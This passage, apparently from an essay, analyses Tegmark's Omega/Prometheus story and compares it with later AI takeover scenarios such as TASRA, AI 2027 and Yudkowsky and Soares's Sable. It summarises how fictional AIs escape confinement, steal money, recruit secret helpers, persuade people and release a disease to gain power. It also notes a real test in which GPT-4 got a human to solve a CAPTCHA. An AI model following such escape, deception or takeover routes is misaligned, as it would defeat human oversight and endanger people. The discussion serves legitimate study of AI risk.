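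Harari's worry applies to both surveys. Asking people what future they want is a good way to choose one only if their wishes are reasonably independent of whoever is asking. In the story, most voters say life is getting better, but by then the Omegas own their news channels and have spent years shaping their views. A survey of these voters would probably show strong support for the Alliance, but it would be hard to know how far to trust that result.

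### An AI that never gets out

In "Enslaved God", one of the twelve futures, the AI stays confined indefinitely, as in the opening version of the story. Conn (2017) writes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* that people could use what it produces "for good or bad depending on the human controllers". Tegmark told his 2018 audience that some of his AI colleagues like this option, but he worried that so much power would corrupt the people who held it, and that the AI might outsmart them and escape.

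In the book, Tegmark also asks how any group could hold such power for thousands of years without misusing it. A single leader can act quickly but may become a tyrant or leave no good successor. A large committee is safer in this respect but may split into factions or become paralysed. If the group is too open, outsiders or the AI can change its values, and if it is too closed, it will fail to learn from its mistakes. Tegmark notes that the Catholic Church has lasted about two thousand years, and that critics have accused it of changing its goals both too much and too little. The Omegas have no arrangement for preventing misuse of their power. Their chief executive chose everyone else, and Tegmark never mentions what happens when that executive dies.

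Even if the arrangement worked perfectly for people, it might wrong the AI. Tegmark asks whether a conscious machine would feel doomed to "a frustrating eternity of obeying the whims of inferior intellects", and points out that boxing could be called solitary confinement. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for making a conscious AI suffer. As examples, Tegmark mentions an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* and the series *Westworld*, in which people torture and murder machines that look human.

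Whether confining Prometheus is wrong depends mostly on whether it has experiences. If it has none, locking it up is no worse than locking up a calculator. If it does have experiences, and Tegmark is right that it would want to leave, the moral problem is worse, because it would probably find its confinement frustrating even if nobody meant it to suffer.

On its first morning, Prometheus does roughly 2,000 person-years of work every ten minutes. At that speed, it would do about 288,000 person-years of work in a day. Fast work need not involve any experience, and much of it could happen in parallel rather than in one mind that could get bored. But if even a small part of it were unpleasant, a year of confinement might contain more suffering than many human lives.

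Tegmark considers two remedies. The controllers could give the AI a pleasant virtual world to enjoy, as long as it used a modest share of its computing power on their problems. He warns that the AI would then want more computing power for its own world, which would give it another reason to break out. Alternatively, they could build a "zombie", an AI without consciousness. It would not suffer, but if it escaped and replaced humanity, the universe might contain no experience at all. No one knows how to check whether a machine is a zombie, either. The survey asked readers a milder version of this question, whether they would want a personal AI helper to be conscious.

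The Omegas never discuss any of this, although the story describes them as idealists strongly committed to helping humanity. They worry constantly about what Prometheus might do to them but never consider whether they might be mistreating it. They could reply that they had no evidence it could feel anything, and that releasing it might harm billions of people who certainly can. That would justify confining it for a while, but it is a weaker excuse for using it to make cartoons or for never asking, in all the years that follow, whether it can feel.

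### Real laboratories in the Omegas' place

In October 2023, Alan D. Thompson, an AI consultant and newsletter writer, published *AGI achieved internally*, an annotated online copy of the prelude (Thompson, 2023). Readers can choose between the original text and versions in which OpenAI or Google DeepMind replaces the Omegas and Prometheus becomes "GPT-7" or "Gemini 5", models that did not yet exist. The title repeats a joke that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made on Reddit a few weeks earlier.

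Alan Thompson's notes connect Tegmark's inventions to real products. Beside the passage on animated films, Thompson mentions AI-generated episodes of *The Flintstones* and *South Park* from 2023. He cites a new AI voice service from ElevenLabs in a note on dubbing, and Khan Academy's use of GPT-4 in one on tailored courses. Where Tegmark writes that the Omegas ran untrusted code inside a virtual machine, Thompson notes that OpenAI already gave ChatGPT's code-writing feature a separate virtual machine for each conversation.

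These comparisons make the story seem closer to reality, but some also show how real events differed from it. Thompson notes that testers of GPT-4 used TaskRabbit, a competitor of MTurk. In that test the AI was the customer and asked a human worker to solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, whereas the Omegas' programs pretend to be the workers. Thompson also remarks that many models of 2023 had access to the web. Real companies sold this access as a feature, while the Omegas treat an internet connection as the worst mistake they could make.

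The substitution weakens the plot, because the Omegas succeed by going unwatched by anyone outside the company. By late 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were two of the most closely watched organisations in the world, and people would have suspected them at once if a new media company had appeared with implausibly good cartoons. Thompson also cuts material for length, including the persuasion campaign, the seven slogans and most of the elections. What remains is largely about money and technology, and the takeover comes rather suddenly at the end.

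### Research papers and later takeover stories

Researchers seem to have made very little use of the Omega story. Searches for it by name in a large online archive of research papers found none that cite it, perhaps because Tegmark took the main ideas from Good, Bostrom and Omohundro, whom academics usually cite for the intelligence explosion or instrumental goals.

Researchers still ask the story's central question, whether the builders of a powerful AI could use it to take over the world. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers what would happen if the United States raced to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to do this. One of its questions for further study is whether a project could gain such a lead through propaganda, manipulation and persuasion instead of physical attacks, cyberattacks or economic strength. The paper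 doesn't recommend such a race, partly because an advanced AI would probably have goals of its own. The Omegas use both persuasion and economic strength. Eight years after the book came out, nobody had established whether either would be enough.

Several papers contain their own short takeover stories, most of which don't involve a monopoly. In *TASRA* (2023), which Russell wrote with the mathematician Andrew Critch, companies automate more and more of their work because automated firms can make deals faster. Almost every company either does the same or fails. The survivors form a self-sufficient "production web" that supplies the world with cheap goods. Their human board members gradually lose track of whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. In the best case, people manage to shut the web down, but this causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.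 Growiec and Prettner describe much the same process in their argument about competitive pressure.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) starts its version even more ordinarily, with people letting AI draft their emails. Companies then hand whole departments over to AI to keep up with their rivals. People keep copying the systems they like best, so an AI that is charming and forms personal relationships spreads widely and becomes hard to remove, without anyone planning it. Unlike Prometheus, which works out how to make people like it, these systems could become likeable through selection alone.

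*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes a path from business to government, but a far more violent one. Two AI systems built to run companies announce that they are the new government. The minority of people who accept them, including employees of the company that made their robots, win a world war with the AIs' help. The survivors live pleasantly for a time, and many fall in love with AI companions. Meanwhile, the AIs build an economy that doesn't need people, then use humans and other living things as raw material. The Omegas need majorities to win elections, but an AI willing to fight could take power with much less support.

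The best-known later story is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells it, a fictional company called OpenBrain spends $100 billion on computing hardware, and its revenue soars as other firms pay high prices for tireless AI workers. Rivals hurry to build data centres, and a foreign power steals one of OpenBrain's most advanced models. OpenBrain's leaders dismiss their safety team's warnings and persuade themselves that quick fixes have solved the problem. In the story's darker ending, the AI gains influence because the government finds it too useful to restrain, and it eventually kills nearly everyone. Unlike the Omega Team, OpenBrain earns its money much as real AI companies do, without fake film studios or invented workers.

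Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell another takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, secretly escapes from the company that built it, gets money online, partly by theft, and finds people to work for it. It later releases a disease that causes cancer, and the survivors give AI more and more computing power in the hope of finding cures.

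| Story | Where the money comes from | How control passes to the AI or its owners |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, opening version | Secret online work, films and inventions | Trusted media, jobs and elections |
| Tegmark, escape version | Secret online work and games | Persuasion, then robot factories |
| *TASRA* | Ordinary trade between automated companies | Companies that keep people in charge go out of business |
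| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Savings from replacing staff | People hand over decisions they can no longer follow |
| *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* | Companies run by AI | A declaration of government, followed by war |
| *AI 2027* | Open sales of AI workers | A government in a race comes to depend on the AI |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Online money-making, including theft | Secret helpers, then a disease that makes people need AI |

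Johnson compares Tegmark's story with Yudkowsky and Soares's and finds that in both, an AI gains power by a subtle economic route that nobody would expect, though he does not suggest that either story borrowed from the other. The comparison works well for the early stages, when Sable and the escaped Prometheus both need money and human helpers and have to avoid notice. It works less well after that, because Sable makes people dependent by giving them a disease, whereas the Omegas offer them jobs, schools and clinics. Johnson also concludes that people can't foresee their own demise because AI is too clever. In the opening version, though, much of the danger is visible to anyone who asks who owns the new companies and television channels, and the Omegas spend much of their effort hiding this.
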